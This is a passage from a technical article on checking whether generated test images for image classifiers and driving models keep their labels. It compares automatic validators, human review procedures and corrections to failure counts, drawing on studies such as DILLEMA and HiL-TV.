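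The team then recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two of them looked at each image and either chose its class or said it didn't belong to the task. The team dropped images on which the two disagreed about validity. The last column of the table shows how many of the images that people judged valid still had the seed's label.

| Images | Generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | Valid to people | Valid images with the seed's label |
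|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Digits | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Digits | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| House numbers | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
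| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The validators agreed with people about validity in 78% of cases, averaged over the two tools and three datasets. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match. But people judged most of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them in about 88% of cases, averaged the same way.

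The validators did worse on invalid images. Of the 95 images that people judged invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29, all of them house numbers. Neither tool rejected any of the 19 invalid handwritten digits or the 6 invalid ImageNet images. SelfOracle's 29 all came from DeepJanus, whose black-and-white outlines look nothing like photographs of house numbers. SelfOracle rejected nearly all of these outlines, including 46 that people could read.

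Such mistakes arise with handwritten digits because every training image has a plain black background, where DeepXplore and DLFuzz often leave faint noise. People ignore the noise, but the autoencoder was not trained to rebuild it, so its error is large. The opposite happens on ImageNet, where the training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder learns to rebuild almost any texture, and it rebuilds a meaningless patchwork of textures just as well.

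### Familiar images with the wrong label

SINVAD's house numbers are the most important case for a tester. Its search, which changes one element of the latent vector at a time, produced 100 images that counted as misclassified, and both validators accepted all of them. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 74 images and judged 67 of those (90%) valid. Only about six of the 67 still showed the original digit, 5. Most of the others were clean house numbers showing a different digit, so the classifier may well have been right about them.

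A few seeds may have been unclear from the start, because some house-number photographs include part of a neighbouring digit. Unclear seeds can't easily explain a figure of 9%, though, because 79% of DeepXplore's valid house numbers kept their label.

Better training would not fix this, because both validators compute a score s(x′) from the generated image x′ alone and accept the image if the score passes a threshold. The training set contains all ten digits, so the validators have to accept a normal 1. If the generator turns a 5 into a normal 1, the image gets the score of a normal 1, whatever the seed showed. Any threshold strict enough to reject this image would also reject real photographs of 1s.

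For a classifier, a tester could train one autoencoder per class and, for example, check images generated from a 5 only with the autoencoder trained on 5s. This should catch a 5 that has turned into a clear 1, but probably not an ambiguous digit halfway between a 5 and a 1. Street scenes can't be grouped into classes this way, because nearly every scene has its own set of bounding boxes.

Removing an object from a street scene can even make the image more typical of the training data. If most of the training photographs show crossings without pedestrians, an autoencoder will probably rebuild an empty crossing at least as well as one with a pedestrian. A generator that erases the pedestrian may therefore improve the score.

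Filtering out unfamiliar images also works against the purpose of the test. Baresi and colleagues found the most driving failures in the conditions that their autoencoder reconstructed worst, so a strict reconstruction threshold would have removed images from those conditions first.

### Comparing the road before and after

To detect a changed label, a validator needs information about the seed. Baresi and colleagues used a measure called OC-TSS (One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation). The segmentation network U-Net marks the road in the seed and in the generated image, and OC-TSS scores the similarity of the two road masks from 0 to 1. Weather and scenery don't affect the score unless they change what the network marks as road.

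To set the threshold, the team took 150 simulator images of straight roads, left bends and right bends, and compared their masks within and across the three groups. After inspecting some of the accepted and rejected images, they chose 0.9. They preferred to reject some good images rather than accept one in which a straight road had become a bend.

An image with added road can pass even this strict threshold. Suppose the similarity is intersection over union and the road covers 15,000 of the image's 51,200 pixels. If the generator adds a side road of 1,500 pixels, the score is 15,000/16,500 = 0.91, so the image passes even though a driver might mistake the side road for the main one.

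To check the validator, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. On 87 of the pairs, at least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer.

| | People: same road | People: different road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Validator rejects | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 64 | 23 | 87 |

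The paper reports that the validator missed invalid images in only 3% of cases. That figure is 3 out of all 87 pairs, and a tester needs different ones:

- Of the accepted images, 3 in 51 (5.9%) are invalid. These are the images that can cause false alarms.
- Of the invalid images, 3 in 23 (13%) pass the validator.
- Of the valid images, 16 in 64 (25%) are rejected unnecessarily.

The sample also overrepresented rejected pairs. For each of the three editing strategies, the team chose 18 pairs that the validator had accepted and 18 that it had rejected. In ordinary use, the validator rejected only 12% of the repainted and refined images, for example. This difference affects the 13% but not the 5.9%, which describes accepted images only.

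Out of 1,000 refined images, the validator would accept 880 and reject 120. If the error rates in the table apply, about 52 of the accepted images and 67 of the rejected ones would be invalid, so the validator would accept 44% of the invalid images instead of 13%. The true rates probably differ between strategies, and the paper doesn't break the table down by strategy, so this example only shows how strongly this percentage depends on the sample.

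The table leaves out the 21 pairs on which people could not agree. The validator had accepted 3 of them and rejected 18, a third of all the images it rejected.

### A missing pedestrian and a dark road

The people in this survey judged only the road, which is also all the validator checks. That is enough for lane keeping on an empty track but almost worthless for a pedestrian detector. If the generator erases a pedestrian on the pavement, the road mask doesn't change and the score stays at 1. If the pedestrian was standing on the road and covered 250 pixels, those pixels now count as road, and the score is 15,000/15,250 = 0.98.

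Adding a mask for pedestrians, as Baresi and colleagues did in their CARLA trial, helps only partly. If several nearby pedestrians cover 5,000 pixels and a distant one covers 250, erasing the distant one leaves 5,000 of 5,250 pixels. The score is 0.95, so the image still passes. The tester should therefore check each labelled object separately instead of grouping objects by class.

The segmentation network can also fail in the generated weather. In a dark scene it may miss part of a road that a person can still make out, and the validator then rejects a good image. Replacing the image takes time, and the test set also loses images that the model under test is likely to struggle with.

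Suppose a generator makes 100 valid night images and the model under test fails on 20 of them. The validator's segmentation network fails to detect the road in 15 images, including 12 of those 20, so the validator removes them. The tester then finds 8 failures in 85 images, a rate of about 9% instead of 20%. The validator has made the model look better than it is, which is the opposite of the error that false alarms cause.

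As a precaution, the tester can run the segmentation network on real photographs taken in similar weather, such as the labelled fog, night, rain and snow images in ACDC. If it can't find the road in those, its results on generated images of that weather are unreliable. When the seed has a hand-made or simulated mask, the tester should also compare the generated image with that mask, which at least removes the network's errors on the seed.

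### Images that are valid by construction

Some methods generate images in a way that is meant to preserve the label, so that no check is needed afterwards. But the guarantee covers only what the method holds fixed, and the label may depend on something else.

Inpainting gives the clearest guarantee that the label survives, because the generator is not allowed to repaint the road and the road therefore keeps its shape. Half of the inpainting pairs in the survey were ones the validator had rejected, although such pairs are very rare in ordinary use. People should have judged the two roads in these pairs to be the same unless the generator had painted extra road beside the original, so some of the 16 unnecessary rejections probably come from them. For a steering model on an empty track, the guarantee is better evidence than the validator's verdict that the label survived.

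Riccio and Tonella's results allow a test of three weaker guarantees.

DLFuzz makes changes meant to be too small for people to notice. Its valid images kept the seed's label in 99% of cases for handwritten digits and 95% for pizzas, but only 50% for house numbers. Changes that nobody notices shouldn't turn a 5 into another digit, so either the small changes added up, since the tool at most limits each change and not their total, or people had trouble reading the seeds themselves. Showing people the unaltered seeds would reveal which explanation is right.

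Feature Perturbations keeps the values inside its generator within the range observed in training. All of its pizza images kept their label, but only about half of its images of digits and house numbers did. Values within that range produce normal-looking images, but these may no longer match the seed's label, as when a 5 becomes a normal-looking 3.

DeepJanus edits each image as a line drawing, so handwritten digits stay clean strokes on a black background. Of the valid digit images it generated, 93% kept their label. With the same approach on house numbers, only 9% did. Riccio and Tonella attribute the drop to line drawings being a poor representation of colour photographs.

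### Combining thirteen measures

OC-TSS comes from *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024), which compares 13 measures of how well a GAN turns simulator images into realistic ones. Three, including FID, score a whole set of images, so they can't be used to accept or reject a single image. The other ten compare two images by their pixels, textures, colours, network features or segmentation masks.

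The team used pix2pix and CycleGAN to translate images for a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping model. They checked whether each measure tracked the driving models' errors, their confidence and the parts of the image that influenced them. The existing measures did not do so consistently, but measures based on network features did better after the team tuned them to each task.

A tester should be careful with this result, because the team compared the measures with the behaviour of driving models rather than with human judgement. They wanted translations on which a model behaves as it does on real photographs. In a test for failures, a measure that predicts the model's errors is a poor basis for rejecting an image, because the tester is looking for those errors.

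Pixel measures fail as a check on labels because they can score a harmless change as worse than one that destroys the label. Suppose snow brightens every pixel of a 320-by-160 image by 40 levels but leaves the label correct. The mean squared error is 1,600. Erasing a pedestrian of 250 pixels, each of which changes by 60 levels, makes the label wrong but gives a mean squared error of about 18, roughly 90 times smaller.

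*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, a tool that combines 13 measures, most of them from the same list, and adds human judgement where the measures are inconclusive.

1. People label some of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), learns to predict these verdicts from the 13 measures.
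3. HiL-TV accepts the classifier's verdict on every remaining pair for which its confidence is high enough, for example 0.95.
4. People label a small random batch of the undecided pairs, the classifier learns from these as well, and the process returns to step 3 until no pairs are left.

The team tried it on two datasets. The first consisted of photographs of power-line equipment in South Korea. SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in such pictures, had used InstructPix2Pix to add light, moderate and heavy rain, fog and snow. Two trained people rejected images with missing parts, invented objects or severe distortion. Company experts then rejected those in which a defect, such as a cracked insulator, had appeared or vanished. Of the 6,493 pairs, 54% were valid. The second dataset consisted of 1,574 pairs of small photographs from Hu and colleagues' experiment. A pair was valid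 if people gave both images the same answer, "car" or "not car".

| Dataset | Pairs labelled by people | Correct verdicts, all pairs | Correct verdicts, automatic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% | 96% | 95% |
| Power lines | 43% | 99% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 48.8% | 96% | 92% |
| Small photographs | 82.1% | 99% | 94% |

The published accuracy includes the pairs that people labelled, which are correct by definition. The last column shows the accuracy calculated without them. On the power-line images, the automatic verdicts are still good and save about 5,200 of 6,493 manual checks. The tool saves much less work on the small photographs. When people labelled about a fifth of those pairs, it reached at most 90.8% accuracy, whereas accepting every pair without any labelling would have been right for 80.7%.

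With equal amounts of labelling, the 13 measures together were on average 15 percentage points more accurate than reconstruction error alone, and 4.6 points more accurate than visual information fidelity, the measure Hu and colleagues used. Adding the loop with people raised accuracy by another 7.5 points, though some of that gain may come from people taking over the hard pairs.

These results are better than Riccio and Tonella's partly because HiL-TV compares each image with its seed and learns from people's verdicts on the same kind of edit. But the classifier still receives 13 numbers for the whole image, and equipment that fills much of the frame affects them far more than a distant pedestrian would.

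### Asking a model about the picture

Newer checks test whether a particular thing is still in the image. In SeFaR, Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition, such as "the light is green". The classifiers averaged 94.5% accuracy on the CARLA images and 96.7% on the NASA rover's. That isn't accurate enough to measure small numbers of bad edits. The classifiers rejected 8.7% of the edited CARLA images, but with an error rate of 5.5%, many of these rejections could be mistakes.

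For the Mars images, the team used a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. They asked it whether each image contained big rocks, and it answered "yes" for 99.7% of them. Without people's answers to the same question, we can't tell whether the edits were reliable or the model nearly always answers yes.

Two works on general image generation do compare vision-language models with people. In a sample of 100 images in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), the model agreed with people 98% of the time on whether the image showed the right subject, and 94.5% of the time on whether it showed the requested context. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that agreement depended heavily on the question. The model and a human annotator agreed in 81% to 99.7% of cases in experiments on colour and on things the prompt said to leave out, but in only 72% for counting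 objects and 63% for reflections. The model's count was within one of the annotator's in 96% of cases.

The last two figures matter most for driving. An error of one object can mean mistaking a street with two pedestrians for the same street with three. In one set of 85 images, the annotator judged that the reflection had disappeared in 44, but the model judged so in only 16. A model that overlooks missing pedestrians as often as it overlooked missing reflections would accept many images whose label is wrong. Neither work tested street scenes, so testers have to measure the agreement again on their own edits and objects.

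The wording of the question and the cropping of the image probably matter too. "Are these two streets equivalent?" requires the model to detect a difference anywhere in the image. Cropping the area around each labelled box and asking whether it contains a person should be easier. A separate question about the whole image is still needed to find added objects.

The question to the vision-language model should leave out the output of the model under test, which might sway the answer. It should also allow the answer "can't tell", which is useful for the dark and foggy images on which segmentation networks fail. A person should check the images without a clear verdict, because deleting them all would remove the hardest valid images from the test.

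## Using human judgement to correct the failure count

A validator lets some bad images through, and the tester doesn't know how many. To find out, the tester has people judge a sample of the accepted images and then uses their verdicts to correct the failure count:

1. Divide the accepted images into those on which the model under test failed and those it passed.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, with at most one image per seed.
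3. Mix in some control images with known answers, and show everything in random order without the model's output.
4. Have several people answer the same question about each image, with "can't tell" as an option.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule written down in advance.
6. Multiply the reported failure rate by the share of sampled failures that people confirm as label-preserving.

### What to ask

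For a classifier, it is best to ask people which class the image shows, if any, as Riccio and Tonella did. The answer shows both whether the image is valid and whether it kept the seed's label, and people who don't know the seed's label can't be swayed by it.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to list as answer options for human assessors. For their pizza images, Riccio and Tonella let assessors choose between "pizza", the class the model had predicted, another real object, and no real object. Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class and the eight classes their classifier predicted most often, which hints less at the expected answer.

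People can't pick a steering angle from a list of named labels. The tester can instead show them the seed and the generated image in random order and ask them to compare the roads, as Baresi and colleagues did.

For a detector, the tester can draw the labelled box on the generated image and ask reviewers whether it contains a person and fits tightly. Asking how many people are in the picture is better than asking "Is the pedestrian still there?", which invites a yes, and it also reveals added pedestrians. For a segmentation model, the tester can draw the outline of the label mask over the generated image so that reviewers can see whether a kerb has moved.

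### How many people, and which ones

Suppose each person gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, independently of the others. The usual rules then give these results:

| Rule | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 10% | none |
| Two people who must agree | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 3% | none |
| Four out of five | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% |

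A majority vote of three people is a good default. Requiring two people to agree takes fewer judgements but leaves nearly a fifth of the images undecided. In practice, people's errors are not independent, because a dark or blurred image misleads everybody. All four rules therefore do worse on hard images than in the table.

Some paid participants click at random, and testers catch them with control questions. Baresi and colleagues used two, one showing a pair of identical roads and the other a pair of entirely different roads, so anyone who always answered "same" failed. Across this survey and one on realism, they discarded 800 of 5,300 responses because of failed control questions. Someone who guesses on two yes-or-no controls still has a one in four chance of passing both. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of ambiguous words in image prompts, describes a stricter procedure. Of 7,765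 people who started five practice tasks with known answers, 6,477 got at least three right and went on to a 21-task exam.

Unaltered seed images also make good controls. If people misread one seed in ten, the tester can't blame the generator for every generated image they misread.

### What to do with disputed images

Dropping disputed images, as Riccio and Tonella did, can make a generator look better than it is. Suppose generator A makes 80 good images and 20 that are obviously broken, and generator B makes 50 good images, 10 broken ones and 40 on which people disagree. Without the disputed images, B scores 50 out of 60, or 83%, and beats A's 80%, although only half of B's images are clearly usable.

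For the pizza images that SINVAD generated from ImageNet seeds, the published share of valid images is 60%. That figure covers only the 10 of 20 images on which the assessors agreed, 6 of which they judged valid. Including the ten disputed images puts the share between 30% (if all ten are invalid) and 80% (if all ten are valid).

Maryam and colleagues ran nearly the same survey but calculated validity as a share of all reported failures, so disputed images lower the generator's validity rate. Under their rule, SINVAD's 60% would be 30%, so the validity rates in the two papers are not comparable.

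The way unclear cases are counted also affects the measured accuracy of automatic checks. *DefaultShift* (2026) compares a program's colour labels for generated objects with the majority answer of three people, who could also answer "unclear". The program matched the majority in 91.2% of the clear cases, which were 87% of the total. Counting the unclear cases as errors lowers its accuracy to 79.3%.

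Another option is for assessors to settle their disagreements by discussion. Two people did this for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) after labelling 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Every image then gets a label, although the more confident person may prevail.

When correcting a failure count, the tester should leave disputed images out of the confirmed failures but keep them in the total. The tester should then repeat the calculation with all disputed images counted as true failures and publish both results.

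Two people can both call an image valid and still disagree on its label, for example if one sees a 3 and the other an 8. Such an image also belongs with the disputed ones.

### Why the failures need their own sample

In the snow example at the start, the generator erased the pedestrian from 50 of 1,000 images, and 48 of these were among the 86 reported failures. A random sample of 100 images would contain about five without a pedestrian. The tester would correctly conclude that 95% of the images had kept their label, and might then trust the failure count, even though 56% of the failures were false alarms.

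Images with a changed label gather among the failures because a good model's correct answers to them count as failures. If a share c of all images has changed and the reported failure rate is R, changed images can make up as much as

$$\frac{c}{R}$$

of the failures. The same 5% of changed images could account for a tenth of the failures of a model that fails half the time, but half of the failures of one that fails on 10% of the images. A random sample also contains few failures when the model is good. In the snow example, it would contain eight or nine out of 100, too few to estimate anything.

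The sample of passed images can be smaller. Its purpose is to find errors the test missed, such as the two pedestrians the model detected in empty snow scenes.

### DILLEMA's two samples

DILLEMA redraws a picture from its edges and a rewritten caption, and its human study includes both kinds of sample. Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 images from ImageNet photographs and used them to test three versions of the ResNet classifier. Five people judged each sampled image, and at least four had to give the same answer.

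In a random sample of 300 images, 299 (99.7%) had kept their label. Among 100 sampled images that ResNet18 had misclassified, the rate was 82.7%.

ResNet18 misclassified 53.29% of all the generated images. If 17.3% of its failures were on images with a wrong label, these alone would make up

$$0.5329 \times 0.173 = 0.092$$

or about 9% of everything DILLEMA generated. The random sample puts the share at 0.3%. With a true share of 9%, a random 300 should contain about 28 bad images, and people found one. Chance does not produce a gap of that size.

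Bad images being more common among the failures doesn't explain the difference between the two samples either. ResNet18 failed so often that about 160 of the 300 random images must have been failures, and at most one of those no longer matched its label. So people accepted about 99% of ResNet18's failures in the random sample and 83% in the other.

The 100 misclassified images may not have been a random draw from all the failures. If they came mostly from difficult classes, for example, they would contain more bad images than a random sample would. The questions may also have differed, since the paper describes the check on misclassified images as a test of whether people could still interpret them.

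A third possibility is that people took the labels to be broader than they were. Mas'udi (2023), the thesis behind DILLEMA, shows a yellow bird that the tool turned blue and says both images should be classified as "bird". ImageNet has no "bird" class. It labels birds by species and dogs mostly by breed. A caption that says only "bird" does not constrain the generator to keep the species, and a survey participant may accept any bird as correct.

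The thesis's results by class fit this. ResNet18 correctly classified at least 96% of the original photographs of each class in the table.

| Class | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Pool table | 96.8% |
| Tiger | 93.6% |
| House finch | 14.4% |
| Robin | 11.2% |
| Dhole (a wild dog) | 1.6% |
| Norwegian elkhound | 0.8% |

ResNet18 classified 26.4% of the generated house finches as goldfinches and 14.4% of the generated jays as indigo buntings, which are small blue birds. Some of these classifications may describe the new picture better than the old label does. If people judged only whether they saw a bird or a dog, even 82.7% is too high. To find out, the tester would have to ask someone who knows birds to identify the species in the generated finch pictures.

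### The corrected failure rate and its interval

The corrected failure rate is the reported rate R times the share s of reported failures that are true:

$$R_{true} = R \times s$$

Over the three classifiers, the average reported rate was 47.0%, and 47.0% × 0.827 = 38.9%, which is the corrected figure in the paper.

The share s comes from a small sample, so it needs an interval. With n judged failures and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

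$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

It works better than the simpler textbook formula when n is small or s is close to 0 or 1. The sample had 100 images, but no whole number out of 100 gives 82.7%, so people must have failed to agree on some of them. The figure fits 81 out of 98, for example, which would put s between 74% and 89%.

| Model | Errors on original photographs | Reported failures | Corrected | 95% interval |
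|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 21.0% | 53.3% | 44.1% | 39% to 47% |
| ResNet50 | 10.2% | 45.5% | 37.6% | 34% to 40% |
| ResNet152 | 5.9% | 42.3% | 35.0% | 31% to 38% |
| Average | 12.4% | 47.0% | 38.9% | 35% to 42% |

The figure 82.7% could also come from 62 out of 75 images, with 25 dropped. The interval for the average would hardly change, at 34% to 42%. But if none of the 25 dropped images had kept its label, s would be 62% and the corrected rate 29%. If all of them had, s would be 87% and the corrected rate 41%. Dropped images can change the corrected rate more than sampling error does, so testers should publish how many they dropped.

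The share also comes only from ResNet18's failures. A better classifier makes fewer real errors on the same images, so false alarms should make up more of its failures. If the 9.2% of images with a wrong label count as failures for every model, the tester should subtract 9.2 points from each reported rate instead of multiplying. This would lower ResNet152's corrected rate from 35.0% to 33.1%.

The corrected rate of 44.1% still counts images with a wrong label in the total. To estimate how often ResNet18 fails on usable images, the tester divides this rate by 90.8%, the share of images that kept their label, and gets 48.5%. This assumes that every image ResNet18 passed had kept its label.

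The error rates on the original photographs come from Mas'udi's thesis and are about four times as high as those in the paper. For ResNet18, the thesis reports 5,257 errors on 25,000 photographs, or 21.0%, which agrees with its reported accuracy of 78.97%. The paper gives 5.26%, which looks like the same count divided by 100,000. DILLEMA therefore raised the average error rate from 12.4% to 47.0%, a factor of about four rather than the 15 that the paper claims. After the correction, the factor is about three.

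Many of the failures started from seeds that ResNet18 already got wrong. Each photograph had five generated versions, and for the photographs that ResNet18 classified correctly, the thesis gives the number of versions it also got right:

| Versions classified correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs | 24.9% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 33.3% |

(The paper swaps the first and last of these figures.) On average, ResNet18 failed on 45% of the edited versions of photographs it had originally got right. This is a better starting point than 53% for measuring the effect of the editing.

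The table also shows why the sample should include at most one image per seed photograph. All five versions are correct for 33% of the photographs, and none are correct for 25%. If the versions failed independently, these figures would be about 5% and 2%. Versions of one photograph mostly succeed or fail together, and the number of correct versions per photograph has more than three times the variance it would have under independence. Judging all five versions therefore adds little information about the failure rate beyond what judging one or two provides. Frames from the same drive have this problem too.

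### Pedestrians in DILLEMA's driving images

Baresi and colleagues also had people check 100 random street images that DILLEMA had made from SHIFT. The question was whether roads, vehicles and pedestrians had survived. The published percentages rest on these numbers:

| What people looked for | Images with a verdict | Preserved | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 93 | 92 | 98.9% | 94% to 99.8% |
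| Vehicles | 24 | 24 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| Pedestrians | 13 | 11 | 84.6% | 58% to 96% |

Only 15 of the 100 images were supposed to show pedestrians, and people could not agree on two of them. With so few images, the generator may be losing pedestrians in anywhere from 4% to 42% of such scenes.

The segmentation model's error rate on pedestrians was 34 percentage points higher on the generated images than on the originals. The paper calls this a critical weakness. Accuracy fell to 38%, so it must have been about 72% on the originals.

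Erased pedestrians lower this accuracy even if the model makes no new mistakes, because the mask still labels their pixels "pedestrian". Let e be the share of pedestrian pixels that no longer show a pedestrian. If the model does as well as before on the others, its measured accuracy falls from 72% to

$$72\% \times (1 - e)$$

With e = 2/13, this is 61%, a drop of 11 points, or about a third of the reported 34-point rise in errors. Across the interval, erased pedestrians would explain between 3 and 30 of those 34 points.

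This calculation assumes that erased pedestrians are average in size. If the generator mostly erases distant ones, which cover few pixels, they explain less than calculated. However, the generator can also move a pedestrian without erasing her. If she is 20 pixels wide and the generator draws her 3 pixels too far to the left, people will say she is still there, but 15% of her mask will cover the background.

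The largest drop was for sidewalks, from 97% to 38%, but the published results include no human check of sidewalks. DILLEMA may have turned many of them into road, grass or snow. Looking at a few dozen images with the sidewalk mask outlined on them would show whether it did.

This was also a random sample. To correct the count of pedestrian errors, the tester would sample from the images in which the model missed a labelled pedestrian and ask people about that pedestrian.

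### How many images to judge

The number depends on the margin of error M that the tester wants for the corrected failure rate. Because that rate is R × s, the margin for s can be as wide as M/R, and the number of failures to judge is about

$$n = \frac{z^2\, s(1-s)}{(M/R)^2}$$

For ResNet18, R is 0.533, and s is about 0.827 from the first survey. To get the corrected rate to within 2 percentage points, the margin for s is 0.02/0.533 = 0.0375, so

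$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.827 \times 0.173}{0.0375^2} \approx 390$$

A tester with no earlier estimate of s should use 0.5, which gives the largest n, here about 680.

Judging 390 failures, with three people per image, would take about five hours of labelling in total. This estimate uses the speed of participants in the survey for *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026), who labelled about 100 generated images in 25 minutes. Halving the margin of error to 1 point would take four times as many images and about 20 hours.

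## Finding out whether the failures occur on real images

People can confirm that a pedestrian is still visible in a generated image, but not why the detector missed her. Generators leave traces that people overlook and real cameras don't produce, such as repeating textures, smeared edges or slightly wrong colours. If one of these traces causes the miss, it is still a true failure, because the image is label-preserving and the model is wrong, but it may never happen on a real road.

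### Why the least realistic images exposed the most failures

Some of the failures in the driving tests by Baresi and colleagues may not occur on real images. Editing by instruction accounted for 411 of the 600 failures. In a separate survey, people rated the realism of single images from 1 to 5 and gave instruction-edited images clearly lower ratings than images from the other two diffusion strategies.

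A lane-keeping model should follow the road whatever the scenery looks like, so stranger scenery may be a harder test that exposes more weaknesses. Alternatively, the models may fail because of distortions that exist only in the generated images, in which case the 411 failures are weak evidence of how the models would drive in a real dust storm.

The results for familiar conditions (sunny, summer and afternoon) count somewhat against the first reading. An autoencoder trained on the models' training images rebuilt all three kinds of edited image about equally well, with errors of 0.074 for editing by instruction, 0.067 for repainting and 0.070 for repainting with refinement, which suggests that all three were about equally unfamiliar to the models. Yet editing by instruction caused 35 failures, compared with 12 for repainting and 22 for repainting with refinement. Something other than unfamiliar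 scenery probably caused the extra failures, either generator traces or changes to the road that the validator missed. However, the autoencoder's error may not reflect small differences in texture.

### Running the generator without changing the weather

A tester can measure the effect of the traces with the control described for DeepRoad and DILLEMA, in which the generator redraws the seed images without changing the weather. All other settings, including the random noise, should stay the same.

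Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs, each showing one pedestrian that the detector finds. The generator makes a clear and a snowy version of each, and people confirm that the pedestrian is visible in all 2,000 images.

| | Found in the snowy version | Missed in the snowy version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the clear version | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Missed in the clear version | 30 | 60 | 90 |
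| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Without the clear versions, the tester would report that snow makes the detector miss 17% of pedestrians. But the detector also misses 9% when the generator redraws the street without snow, so snow adds only 8 percentage points. If b is the number missed only in snow, c the number missed only in clear weather and n the number of seeds, the standard error of this difference is

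$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{110 + 30 - 6.4} \approx 0.012$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 10 points.

Some of the 9% may not come from traces. The tester kept only seeds that the detector got right, including some it barely got right, and almost any redrawing can cause the detector to miss those.

The table also helps in choosing which failures to investigate. The 60 pedestrians missed in both versions are poor examples of a weakness in snow. The 110 missed only in snow are better examples, though some of those misses are probably due to chance. Snow is unlikely to make a pedestrian easier to find, so the 30 missed only in clear weather are a rough indication of how much the result varies from one generated image to the next. Generating several snowy versions of each image with new random noise would show which of the 110 the model misses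 consistently.

A similar control works for added objects. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, used Stable Diffusion to paint objects such as elephants and sofas into street photographs, to test whether segmentation models become uncertain about objects outside their classes. Because the models might have been reacting to traces of the generator instead, the team also painted in cars, which are one of the models' classes. The models responded to the painted cars much as they did to real ones, and quite differently from how they responded to the unknown objects, so traces of the generator were not the main cause of the uncertainty.

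This kind of control can't detect flaws that appear only in the snow images. For example, a generator may draw clear streets almost perfectly but give every snowy roof the same white texture. The clear version doesn't contain that texture, so the tester would attribute its effect to snow.

### Comparing with photographs of real weather

Testers need photographs of real snow to find errors in how a generator draws it. Suppose the tester in the example has labelled photographs from the same streets, with 500 visible pedestrians in clear weather and 500 in snow. The detector misses 4% of the pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in snow. Real snow therefore raises the miss rate by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 9. That interval includes the 8 points from the controlled test but not the original 17.

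The choice of clear photographs also matters, because a tester who compared snowy photographs from one city with clear ones from another couldn't separate the effect of snow from differences between the cities, cameras and traffic.

ACDC pairs its bad-weather photographs with clear-weather ones of the same places. A tester can use a clear photograph as the seed, add generated snow, and compare the model's output on the generated image with its output on the real snowy photograph. This works for roads, buildings and signs, but not for cars and pedestrians, which will have moved between the two photographs.

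Checking that artificial weather looks like real weather is a weaker test. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting models, adjusts its artificial rain and snow to match real photographs. For each kind of weather, it uses two measurements of appearance that distinguish bad weather from clear, and requires the artificial images to fall within the middle 80% of the real values. The paper notes that this does not test whether the models that cope best with artificial weather also cope best with real weather.

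### Ranking 40 models on generated and real images

Loiseau and colleagues tested this for segmentation by scoring each of 40 public models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on generated images and on real photographs of the same condition. The photographs of night, rain, snow and fog came from ACDC, and photographs of streets unlike the German ones in Cityscapes came from an Indian driving dataset.

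They made the generated images from Cityscapes masks, which also served as the labels. They trained ControlNet to turn masks into street photographs, using only Cityscapes, then gave it masks it had not been trained on, each with a caption ending in a phrase such as "in snow". The generator had learned what snow looks like during Stable Diffusion's original training, so the team needed no photographs of snowy streets.

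For each condition, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on the two sets, which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table also includes a physics-based fog simulator and TSIT, a GAN trained on real bad-weather photographs.

| Source of the test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
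| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

These correlations mean little without a baseline, because a good model tends to do well on any street image. The team therefore also correlated the scores on unaltered Cityscapes photographs with those on real bad weather. For night, that correlation was less than half the 0.85 for generated images, so the generated images clearly helped identify the models that work at night. For fog, the correlation was 0.78 with the unaltered photographs and no higher with the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

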